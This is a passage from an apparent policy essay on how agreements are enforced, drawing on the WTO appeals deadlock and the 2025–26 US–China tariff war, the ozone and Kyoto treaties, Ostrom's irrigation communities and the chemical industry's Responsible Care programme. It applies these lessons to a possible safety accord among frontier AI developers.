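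China ran into this obstacle in 2026. On 30 January, a panel issued its report on China's challenge to American clean-energy tax credits. The United States appealed, and the report came off the agenda of the 24 February meeting that was due to adopt it, according to the WTO's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). Other governments do the same. By April 2025, losing parties had appealed 32 rulings to a body that could not hear them, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*. In November 2025, even the European Union, a leading critic of the practice, appealed a ruling about its duties on Indonesian steel.

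The EU led a group of members in building a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members agree in advance to settle appeals under a little-used article of the WTO treaty that allows two parties to choose binding arbitration. The result binds them without a vote by the other WTO members. Cambodia became the 62nd member in September 2026, bringing coverage to 60.4 percent of world trade, according to *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (The Brussels Times, 2026). China, Japan and Brazil are also members.

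Pelc finds signs that the arrangement deters harmful trade measures. Members have become less likely to impose them on each other, and the effect grows over time. Part of the difference may be that governments that like rules were the ones that joined. A larger limit is that the arrangement covers only disputes between members, and the United States has stayed out, so Brazil cannot use it against the United States. Pelc finds that governments join mainly when they face many foreign barriers they would like to challenge, and that the United States does not fit this profile.

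### From 10 percent to 145 percent in ten weeks

The United States and China had largely stopped using the WTO to settle their main disputes by the time President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump imposed new tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on national emergencies, first over the fentanyl trade and then over trade deficits. In the table, the American figures are running totals of these tariffs on most Chinese goods, and the Chinese figures from April onwards are running totals on all American goods.

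| US announcement in 2025 | US tariff | China's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 10% | 4 February: 10–15% on fuels, farm machinery and some vehicles |
| 3 March | 20% | 4 March: 10–15% on farm goods |
| 2 April | 54% | 4 April: 34% on all goods |
| 8 April | 104% | 9 April: 84% |
| 9 April | 145% | 11 April: 125% |

In April 2025, each Chinese tariff increase equalled the American one before it, first at 34 percentage points, then 50, then 41. This was the response in kind that the theory of reciprocity recommends. Tariffs kept rising because the United States treated each Chinese response as a new offence and retaliated.

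Retaliation took only a day or two. In the tariff model of Bonadio and colleagues, a response within three months is enough to keep even a very impatient China to free trade. Such speed should have been a strong deterrent, but a quick penalty deters only a government that expects it to hurt. The United States bought about three times as much from China as it sold there, so at equal rates China's tariffs covered much less trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 April that China was playing with "a pair of twos". Trump also wanted tariffs to raise revenue and bring factories home, which made mutual tariffs less of a punishment.

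Tariff increases also stop doing damage once tariffs are high enough to end trade. When China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent, it said it would ignore further American increases because American goods could no longer sell in China at that rate.

### What neither side could quickly replace

On 4 April China also began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, motors and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and building refineries elsewhere takes years. Shipments slowed within weeks, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. The United States controlled jet engine parts and chip design software that Chinese firms could not easily get elsewhere.

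In Geneva on 12 May, the two governments agreed to cut US tariffs to 30 percent and Chinese tariffs to 10 percent. Each cancelled 91 of the percentage points it had added in April, suspended another 24 for 90 days and kept 10. The United States also kept the 20 points it had added in February and March.

The two countries soon accused each other of breaking the deal. China had promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April, but it still required licences for rare earths and issued them slowly. Trump said on 30 May that China had "totally violated" the agreement. China objected to new American warnings against using Chinese AI chips. The United States held back exports of design software, engine parts and ethane. In London in June, it agreed to resume them in exchange for faster rare-earth licences. In August the two countries extended the truce to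 10 November.

The autumn round followed the same course. On 29 September the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff the next day. On 30 October Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend the new controls for a year. The United States dropped the tariff threat and halved its fentanyl tariff, bringing its total to 20 percent. China kept its 10 percent tariff and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year.

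It is hard to tell how much rare earths contributed to the climb-down in May. Tariffs above 100 percent were also hurting American importers, and the United States had already exempted smartphones and computers on 11 April. The October dispute provides clearer evidence because tariff rates had not changed since May. It was about export controls and ended within a month, before the 100 percent tariff or most of the new Chinese controls took effect.

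### The truce after the Supreme Court ruling

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law did not authorize tariffs. The decision removed the whole American side of the tariff bargain, although China had won no concession and no international judge had ruled. The administration began rebuilding the tariffs under other laws. In *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*, Almazora (2026) reports that federal courts cut down the administration's tariff programme twice during the year.

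China treated the negotiated rate as still binding. *US so-called 'overcapacity' tariffs can't fix productivity woes* (Chen, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the United States had promised to keep replacement tariffs at or below 20 percent, and put them at 12.5 percent in August. On 25 November, USTR proposed raising the total to as much as 20 percent for most Chinese goods. The proposal "mirrors the rate" agreed in October 2025, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026). It had not taken effect by early December.

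Most of the other terms still hold, but only until 10 January 2027. Reuters' *China extends US trade truce by two months* (2026) reports that China is keeping its 10 percent tariff, leaving the other 24 percentage points suspended and extending its export waivers for certain critical minerals. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma Tong, 2026) reports that the United States has again suspended its shipping measures and its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. A plan to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side was still unfinished in November.

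The suspended 24 percentage points of tariffs have come to resemble a penalty fixed in advance, since both governments know which tariffs return if the truce lapses. But only China can still make that threat in its original form. The American tariffs that China's were meant to match no longer exist, and USTR will not open hearings on the proposed replacement until 25 January, two weeks after the truce is due to expire.

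### Speed, size and the meaning of a breach

China responded to US tariff increases within days, whereas Brazil waited more than seven years for permission to retaliate over cotton. The three rounds in April took nine days, which left almost no time for talks between one increase and the next.

WTO rules would have limited each act of retaliation to the harm done, under the rule of equivalence. More importantly, they would have made the retaliation lawful. A country that suffers authorized retaliation has no right to retaliate in return, so the exchange stops after one reply. If every reply is a new offence that deserves a full reply, the exchange has no built-in end. If each side answered with half of what it had just received, an initial increase of 34 percentage points would lead to 17, then 8.5, and the two sides' combined increases would never exceed 68 points. In April the two countries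 added 250 points between them. They stopped because of lost trade and a shortage of inputs, not because of any agreed limit.

The two governments have also never agreed on what counts as a breach. WTO members promise not to decide for themselves that another member has broken the rules. Under Section 301, however, USTR investigates, decides and sets the penalty, and it can do so without finding that an agreement was broken. USTR (2026) based the November proposals on a finding that 14 economies' manufacturing policies were "unreasonable". It treated a 20 percent tariff on China as compliant, calling it an "agreement rate", according to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). But China's commerce ministry said the investigation violated WTO rules, as Ma Jingjing (2026) reports in *US urged to fully implement consensus reached by two countries'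 leaders*.

No judge rules on disputes over performance either. In September 2026 Bessent said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). The United States extended the truce anyway. That was probably sensible, but it means that how large a shortfall is tolerated depends on what else the two governments want at the time.

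### A restored bargain, or rule by the strongest

One reading of these two years is that reciprocity worked without a court. The US tariff of 145 percent and the Chinese tariff of 125 percent lasted about a month. The truce has survived accusations of cheating, a second round of export controls and a court ruling that struck down half of it. Unilateral pressure has also led to better rules before. When the old dispute system was deadlocked in the 1970s and 1980s, the United States used its own law to punish trading partners, and Pelc notes that this helped bring about the WTO's system of binding rulings.

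The opposite reading is that bargaining power replaced the rules. The truce left both countries with higher tariffs than in January 2025, and its latest extension lasts only two months. Other countries' treatment has depended on what they could offer or threaten. Chinese overcapacity has been the main American grievance for years, yet USTR's November proposals set a ceiling of 20 percent for China, against 25 percent for India and 35 percent for Vietnam, which has no equivalent of China's rare earths to bargain with. Vietnam's rate would fall to 20 percent if it signed a trade agreement with Washington. Bargaining power does not explain every rate, since the EU and Japan would pay 15 percent after reaching deals without retaliating.

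The second reading fits the evidence better. Reciprocity restored a bargain between two countries that could seriously damage each other, but it gave little protection to anyone else. In the payoff table from the first section, punishment for a breach lowers a party's payoff to 1. If the others can lower a dominant party's payoff only to 2.5, the smallest d at which it keeps the agreement rises from 0.5 to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If they cannot push it below the 3 it receives from mutual restraint, no value of d is high enough. Specifying the penalty more precisely would not change these results, because a penalty binds a party only if the others can hurt it.

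Frontier AI developers are also unequal, so losing access to shared safety research or joint testing might hurt a small developer badly and barely affect the leader whose work the others rely on. An accord could effectively penalize the leader only by withholding something it needs and cannot soon replace, such as computing chips, and whoever controls that supply would hold power over all the members. The accord would also need a way to appoint judges or inspectors without every member's consent. Otherwise a developer that expected to lose a case could keep the seats empty by withholding its consent, as the United States did.

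## The ozone and Kyoto treaties: penalties and the choice to join

When one country imposes an unlawful tariff, another can respond with a tariff that mainly hurts the first. Members of an environmental treaty can't retaliate this way, because if one country emits more greenhouse gas than it promised and another responds by emitting more too, the extra warming harms every country, including those that kept their promises. Members need some other penalty, and their choice also affects which countries join and stay.

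Two treaties dealt with this problem very differently. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most harmful ultraviolet light in the upper atmosphere. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Many ozone-destroying chemicals also warm the climate, and the economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, cites an estimate that the Montreal Protocol had therefore already cut greenhouse gases four times as much as Kyoto's negotiators aimed to.

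### A threat that was enough

The ozone treaty's trade ban is in *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Members had to ban imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty from 1990, and exports to those countries from 1993. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products, and to offer no new subsidies, credits or insurance programmes for selling CFC-making equipment to non-members. A non-member can still trade freely if it keeps to the treaty's limits, reports its data and persuades the members that it has done so.

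An outsider that made CFCs would lose its customers in member countries, and one that bought them would lose its suppliers there. These losses would grow with every country that joined. Carrying out the threat was also in members' own interest, because without a trade ban, production could shift to countries outside the treaty, which economists call leakage, and undercut members' factories. Barrett considers the ban the main incentive to join and comply, and reports that members never had to impose it.

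The treaty also gave poorer countries easier limits at first, and in 1990 members added a Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay for poorer members to switch to other chemicals. By July 2007 the rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

A separate non-compliance procedure deals with members that fail to meet their obligations. Any member can report another, or itself, to a committee of ten countries, which looks for a friendly solution and advises the full membership. The members can offer the reported country help, issue a caution or suspend some of its rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia reported that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports and made aid depend on its progress, and Russia ended production in 2000.

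### Kyoto's self-inflicted penalty

Kyoto's procedure looked tougher. Its compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice and arranged aid, and an enforcement branch of ten members with legal experience. The United Nations' *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) lists three consequences for a country that exceeded its limit in the first period, from 2008 to 2012:

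- It had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30 percent added.
- It had to submit a plan for returning to compliance within three months.
- It could no longer sell emission allowances to other countries.

The time limits added up to about 35 weeks even if the accused country used every chance to reply, although the branch could extend them. An appeal did not suspend the penalty, so a losing country could not stall by appealing, the way losing countries now do at the WTO. In 2006, when the committee was about to start work, the head of UNEP said that Kyoto "also has teeth", according to IEMA's *Compliance body set up for Kyoto Protocol on reducing greenhouse gases* (2006).

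Barrett explains why the penalty was so weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an additional 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could demand one 130 tonnes looser and lose nothing. It could also miss the next target and carry the penalty forward again. Kyoto relied on the violator to punish itself, whereas the injured country imposes a WTO penalty. Any such penalty under Kyoto also needed a treaty amendment to be legally binding, and members had not adopted one by 2008. Other members could enforce the ban on selling allowances, but excluding a large seller would have raised the price for every country that needed to buy them.

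The enforcement branch did act on smaller matters. Its decisions on Greece and Canada both concerned record-keeping (United Nations, 2008). Greece lost its right to trade allowances for about seven months, until it repaired its emissions inventory.

Canada's emissions were a much larger problem. Canada had promised to cut them to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 percent above that target, and its government soon gave up on meeting it. The encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol* records that Canada withdrew in 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, when the branch could not yet rule on Canada's emissions because it needed reviewed figures for 2012.

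By leaving the treaty, Canada avoided a finding of breach and the pressure to spend billions on foreign allowances. The 30 percent penalty was probably not the main reason it left, since Canada could have escaped the penalty by staying in and refusing a limit for the second period, as Japan and Russia did. Canada also had to compete with the United States, which had signed Kyoto but never ratified it and so faced no penalty.

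### How a larger fine can empty a treaty

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that treaties have to change countries' incentives so that cooperating is in their interest, and that most fail to do so. A penalty that falls only on members gives countries a reason to leave or never join, while a trade measure against outsiders gives them a reason to join.

Suppose five countries, A to E, are considering a treaty to cut pollution. The cuts would cost A $10 million a year, B $20 million, C $30 million, D $40 million and E $50 million. Each member gains $9 million in goodwill and influence for every country in the treaty, itself included, so membership is worth $45 million to each if all five join. The cleaner air does not affect the decision to join, because outsiders enjoy it too. A member can either make its cuts or pay a fine.

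| Fine ($ million) | Countries that stay | Countries that cut pollution |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2 |
| 44 | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 |

At a fine of 25, A and B make their cuts because that is cheaper than paying, while the others pay and still gain 20 each. At 44, C and D also make their cuts, and E pays the fine and gains 1. At 46, E would lose 1 by paying and 5 by cutting, so it leaves. Membership is then worth only 36 to each of the remaining four, which is less than the 40 that D's cuts cost, so D leaves too. C, B and A then leave for the same reason.

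Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider $5 million per member. E would lose $20 million by leaving the other four, but only $5 million by staying and cutting its pollution. All five then stay and comply, even if the fine is $60 million. A $6 million payment from the others would make E better off than it would be with no treaty. The Multilateral Fund did roughly this for poorer countries.

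The ban has no force until someone has joined. A would lose 1 by joining alone. Once A has joined, B loses less by joining than by staying out, and the same is then true of C, D and E in turn. The ozone treaty dealt with the first joiner's loss by taking effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption.

Treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste also restrict trade with non-members, as Shepherd (2014) notes in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*. Barrett doubts that a general trade ban would work for the climate. Nearly all goods involve some emissions, so the ban would have to be very broad, and harsher threats are usually less credible. Countries that thought the treaty unfair might also retaliate. He warns that fixing one part of a treaty tends to weaken another. After the United States rejected Kyoto,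 for example, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they received generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land, which kept them in the treaty but reduced the cuts it required.

### Help or punishment

In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) argue that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They concede that nobody can measure how often countries comply in general, but think it reasonable to assume that most intend to. Governments help write the treaties they sign, officials tend to follow established rules, and leaders feel some obligation to obey the law. In their view, apparent breaches often come from unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large economic changes take. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to reduce sulphur emissions it has to regulate power stations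 and drivers, which takes money and expertise. They expect clearer rules and practical help to do more good than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organize.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answer with the example of a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75 percent and still makes few mistakes, perhaps only because it has chosen easier music. Governments also choose what to promise, so high compliance may simply mean that they promised little. The article measures a treaty's depth by how far countries must depart from what they would have done without it. In its tariff model, where countries would otherwise charge tariffs of 100 percent and the discount factor d is 0.95, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than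 about 37 percent.

Their best real example is oil pollution. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit or more. Governments then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which kept the seawater they carried for balance from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive, but inspectors could see whether a ship had them. Ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Breaches became easier to see just as penalties became heavier, so the case cannot show how much each change contributed.

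The ozone treaty gives some support to both sides. Russia and many developing countries needed money and technical help, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Downs and colleagues call the treaty shallow, citing research that found polluters were already willing to make the first cuts. But members had adjusted or amended it seven times by 1998, and the trade ban also expanded. The original UNEP text prohibited only developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-members, while the current version binds every member and covers more chemicals. Stronger enforcement accompanied deeper commitments, as the enforcement view predicts, but so did more aid. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap and CFC makers were well placed to sell them.

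Kyoto fits the enforcement view better. Canada had a clear numerical target and a capable government, so neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains why it gave up. Russia and Ukraine, by contrast, could comply without effort. Their limits were set at the level of their base year, and by 2005 economic collapse had left their emissions 29 and 55 percent below it. Chayes and Chayes would probably reply that when breaches are widespread, the original bargain did not reflect the members' interests. They would then come close to conceding that countries keep the promises that suit them. They also mention that whaling treaty members kept within their quotas, but the quotas were so high that the whale population crashed.

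### What an accord could withhold from outsiders

If an AI accord fined only its members, a developer could avoid the fines by staying out, so the accord would need to control something that outsiders want. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, has proposed such a system for governments. Countries that agreed to halt work on superintelligence would deny outsiders advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and ban imports of AI services from them. Members could use shared computing for approved purposes.

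Chips are the closest equivalent to CFCs because so few companies supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced machines for making them. But the ozone treaty's ban protected members' own factories, whereas a chip company that turns away a developer loses the sale. A government would probably have to order the company to refuse, since developers do not control the supply and competition law may prevent them from organizing a boycott. A chip ban would also work slowly, because a developer could keep using the chips it already had.

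Cutting off rented cloud computing would work much faster, but it would not stop developers that own their data centres, such as Google. Governments and large companies could agree to buy AI services only from members, which would reduce an outsider's revenue without preventing it from building a dangerous system for its own use. Insurers could refuse to cover outsiders or their customers. That would matter most to small developers, since the richest could bear many losses themselves.

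Members would also need a way to stop each other from leaving as easily as Canada did. Under the MIRI team's proposal, a departing country would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralize its chip clusters. That relies on the country's cooperation, just as Kyoto's penalty did, so the proposal backs it with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, the seizure or destruction of hardware. Companies have no such powers. They could require a deposit from each member that it would forfeit by leaving, but this would make joining less attractive.

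A capable outsider would do far more damage to an AI accord than to the ozone treaty. A country responsible for 5 percent of CFC emissions causes about 5 percent of the harm, but one AI developer could overtake all the members while they slowed down, or cause the accident they were trying to prevent. Its absence from the accord could also set off a collapse like the one that began with E in the example. Barrett notes that countries would need no outside enforcement if crossing a known threshold meant certain catastrophe for all of them. AI developers do not agree on whether such a threshold exists or where it lies.

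An AI accord could copy the ozone treaty's exemption for outsiders that follow the rules. A developer whose government would not let it sign could then keep its access to chips and customers by following the same rules and accepting the same inspections. But inspectors would have to be able to detect a breach. CFCs leave traces in the air, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite research from 2019 that found a rise in emissions of one banned type, CFC-11, from China. A skipped safety test leaves no comparable trace. Developers could therefore follow Barrett's advice on climate treaties and make separate agreements for separate problems. They could then enforce a rule that inspectors can check, such as outside testing before release, without tying it to an unverifiable promise about secret research.

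## Irrigators, chemical makers and nuclear operators: when graduated sanctions work

Farmers who share an irrigation canal have much the same problem as countries that share an atmosphere. Each farmer gains by taking more than the agreed amount, but if enough do, the farms at the end of the canal run dry. In *Governing the Commons*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) describes communities that had kept their own rules for centuries with little help from any government. Policy analysts have nonetheless often assumed that people who share a resource will pursue immediate gain and fail to cooperate, as she notes in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999).

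### Fines of a few pennies

On 29 May 1435, 84 farmers who drew water from two canals near Valencia, in eastern Spain, met in a monastery to approve written rules. The rules set out who had a right to water, how to share it in wet and dry years, who would maintain the canals, which officials to elect and what fines to charge. Many of the customs were older, and some probably dated from the period of Muslim rule, which ended in Valencia in 1238.

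Farmers in Valencia's *huerta*, the irrigated land around the city, usually take water in a fixed order. When the water reaches a farm, the farmer opens a gate, takes what the crops need without wasting any, and lets the water pass to the next farm. Anyone who isn't ready misses the turn, so the next farmer waits by the canal and can easily see whether a neighbour is cheating. The farmers also pay guards called ditch-riders to patrol the canals. The elected head of each canal, the syndic, supervises the guards and must farm land on the canal too.

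On Thursday mornings, the syndics of seven irrigation canals in Valencia sit as a court outside the cathedral, without lawyers. The syndic whose canal is in dispute steps aside, and the others decide at once in front of a crowd, whereas the WTO panel in the cotton case took nearly 18 months to rule.

Books of fines survive from Castellón, a nearby town with a very similar system. Officials there recorded 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases, and farmers brought the rest. About two-thirds of the people fined in a year did not appear in the book again that year. Ostrom estimates that 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and that the books record about 200 thefts a year:

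200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.008

That is one theft for every 125 opportunities. The guards must have missed some, but even if there were four times as many thefts, farmers still followed the rule about 97 percent of the time.

The authorized fines were high, but the historian Thomas Glick, whom Ostrom quotes, found that officials usually charged "a few pennies at the most". The amount varied with the seriousness of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. Officials could have made more money by charging higher fines, since the syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser the rest.

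Ostrom drew eight design principles from cases like these, based on features that long-lasting communities shared. One is that monitors are users of the resource themselves or answer to the users. Another is graduated sanctions, which in her version depend on the seriousness and context of the offence. In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, an offender usually paid the guard in sake, but the village could also shun or banish someone.

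### Why a small first penalty can beat a harsh one

Ostrom never saw a community respond to a single breach by ending cooperation for good, which is what the simplest models of repeated games assume. In her account, each user makes a conditional commitment to keep the rules, except in dire emergencies, as long as most others do. Users don't need perfect compliance, but they need to know that they aren't the only ones holding back. Even a small fine gives them that information by showing everyone, including the offender, that the guards catch people who break the rules.

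A small fine also does less damage when the offender meant no harm. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a guard once found thirty people, some of them heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. They needed the poles to support their vegetables and thought the village headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. The village fined them but let them pay by donating to the school. Rules can also be unclear. If every farmer must send one person for one day to clean the canal, farmers may disagree about whether a child counts or whether four hours is a day's work.

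Suppose 100 farmers each make one honest mistake a year and guards notice half of them. If the fine is 10, the community collects 500 a year from people who did not intend to cheat, compared with 50 if the fine is 1.

Guards may also hesitate to ruin a neighbour. Suppose they report everyone they catch when the fine is 1, but only one person in ten when it is 10. The expected penalty for a breach is then the same in both cases:

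0.5 × 1 = 0.5

0.5 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5

The harsh fine deters no better than the small one, and the few people who pay it will probably resent being singled out.

### Evidence from other communities and the laboratory

Ostrom chose communities that had lasted, so her cases alone could not show how often the same features appear in communities that fail. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, reviewed 91 later studies and coded 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. For each case they recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many cases lacked information on some principles, so the totals in the table differ.

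| Feature | Successful cases where it was present | Successful cases where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Active monitors | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |

Communities with graduated sanctions succeeded more often, but the difference was much larger between communities with and without monitors who answered to the users. In one Nepalese forest, households paid and supervised the guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, and overcutting was becoming a problem by the end of the study.

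These comparisons cannot prove that the sanctions caused the success. Communities that are good at organizing themselves may adopt several of the principles at once. Trouble can also lead to more policing. A study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hired guards when a forest was already in decline. A community without graduated sanctions may have had no penalties at all, so the figures don't show that rising penalties work better than uniformly harsh ones.

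Graduated penalties also have to be enforced. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. Some researchers question whether close-knit communities need penalties at all. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred to spend their time reaching agreement rather than punishing each other.

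Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of penalties from the effect of talking. In *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight students draw repeatedly on a shared resource that paid less as the group used it more. Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other earned about a fifth of what the resource could yield. Students who could pay to fine one another, but could not talk, used the resource more carefully, though the cost of the fines wiped out the benefit. Groups that could talk once and then chose their own system of fines earned about nine-tenths of the maximum after paying for the fines. These results suggest that penalties work much better when people have agreed on what the penalties are for, although the experiment did not compare rising penalties with fixed ones.

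### A ladder of penalties

Suppose each breach of a rule gains the violator 2 and guards detect half of all breaches. The penalty is 1 the first time they catch a violator, 4 the second time and 10 the third.

| Times caught before | Penalty if caught | Expected penalty | Gain minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | −3 |

If we ignore the higher penalties for later breaches, cheating until first caught is worthwhile. An undetected breach doesn't raise the next penalty, so someone who does this will cheat twice on average, gaining 4 and losing 1. In practice, people may have some reason to hold back, because they want to save the lowest penalty for a real emergency. To deter even the first breach with certainty, the first penalty would have to be more than 4.

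An irrigation community can tolerate this. A stolen turn of water harms the neighbours, but the canal still runs the next day, and a farmer who keeps stealing soon faces penalties that outweigh the gain. Graduated sanctions fail when the first breach is decisive. If a single breach is worth 100 to the violator, the first penalty has to exceed 200 to deter it at the same rate of detection. After the breach, the violator may also be too powerful to punish, and heavier penalties for repeat breaches are useless if there is no second breach.

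During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, breaking a dike to steal water could do enormous harm, and even the guards were tempted. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over. The village did not rely on fining thieves afterwards, because the water would already have been gone.

An AI accord could use graduated sanctions for late safety reports or incomplete tests, and start with heavier penalties for serious offences. But to deal with a secret advance that puts one developer permanently ahead, it would need something closer to Shiwa's patrols.

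### Responsible Care: a promise without a penalty

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself with almost no sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry for this and other accidents. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

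The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required members to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none for this when the first major study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, appeared in 2000.

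King and Lenox compared members with non-members using plants' reports to the government on their toxic emissions. The data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so the researchers gave more weight to those with lower thresholds for reporting spills. A pound of a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, whose threshold was 5,000 pounds. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

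The firms that joined were larger and better known than other chemical firms, and polluted more for their size and branch. Neither of two statistical models showed members reducing their relative emissions faster than non-members. In one, members were slower. In the other, which allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was not statistically significant. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period, so members did improve, but no faster than before the programme began.

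King and Lenox suggest that the programme partly served to hide careless firms. Outsiders could not easily tell careful members from careless ones, so a careless firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. King and Lenox also note that competition law limits the penalties rival firms can impose on each other.

Their second model could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a draft of their own study. To separate the effect of membership from existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't, they looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join without directly changing emissions from the same company's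 plant in Louisiana.

The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year on average, so the increase was equivalent to losing three to four years of progress.

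The same researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) reports that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 percent. A different method put the reduction at only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) offers one explanation, which is that safety is in a firm's own interest. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant, whereas outsiders bear much of the harm from toxic emissions. Askell and colleagues argue that much of the harm from AI would likewise fall on outsiders.

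### What outside certification changed

The trade association introduced outside checks gradually. In 1996 it began having industry peers review companies' management, but Li and colleagues note that these reviews were not audits and did not identify violations of regulations. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organization, had phoned 192 plants to ask nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58 percent responded, and 17 percent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

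From 2005, members had to be certified by independent auditors every three years. If a lack of checking had been the programme's main weakness, members should have improved relative to other firms. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found the same for accidents at 1,136 plants.

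Firms' own interest in safety could explain the result for accidents, but not the one for pollution, where members had been doing worse than similar firms. A more likely explanation is that the auditors certified management practices, and a company can have a proper procedure for setting pollution targets and still set easy ones. The studies don't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that outside inspection achieves little when the rules don't require specific results.

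The programme may still have given its members what they wanted. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish will lose their catch whatever the public thinks, but a trade association can protect its members by improving their image. An AI accord could similarly reassure governments and customers without making the systems safer.

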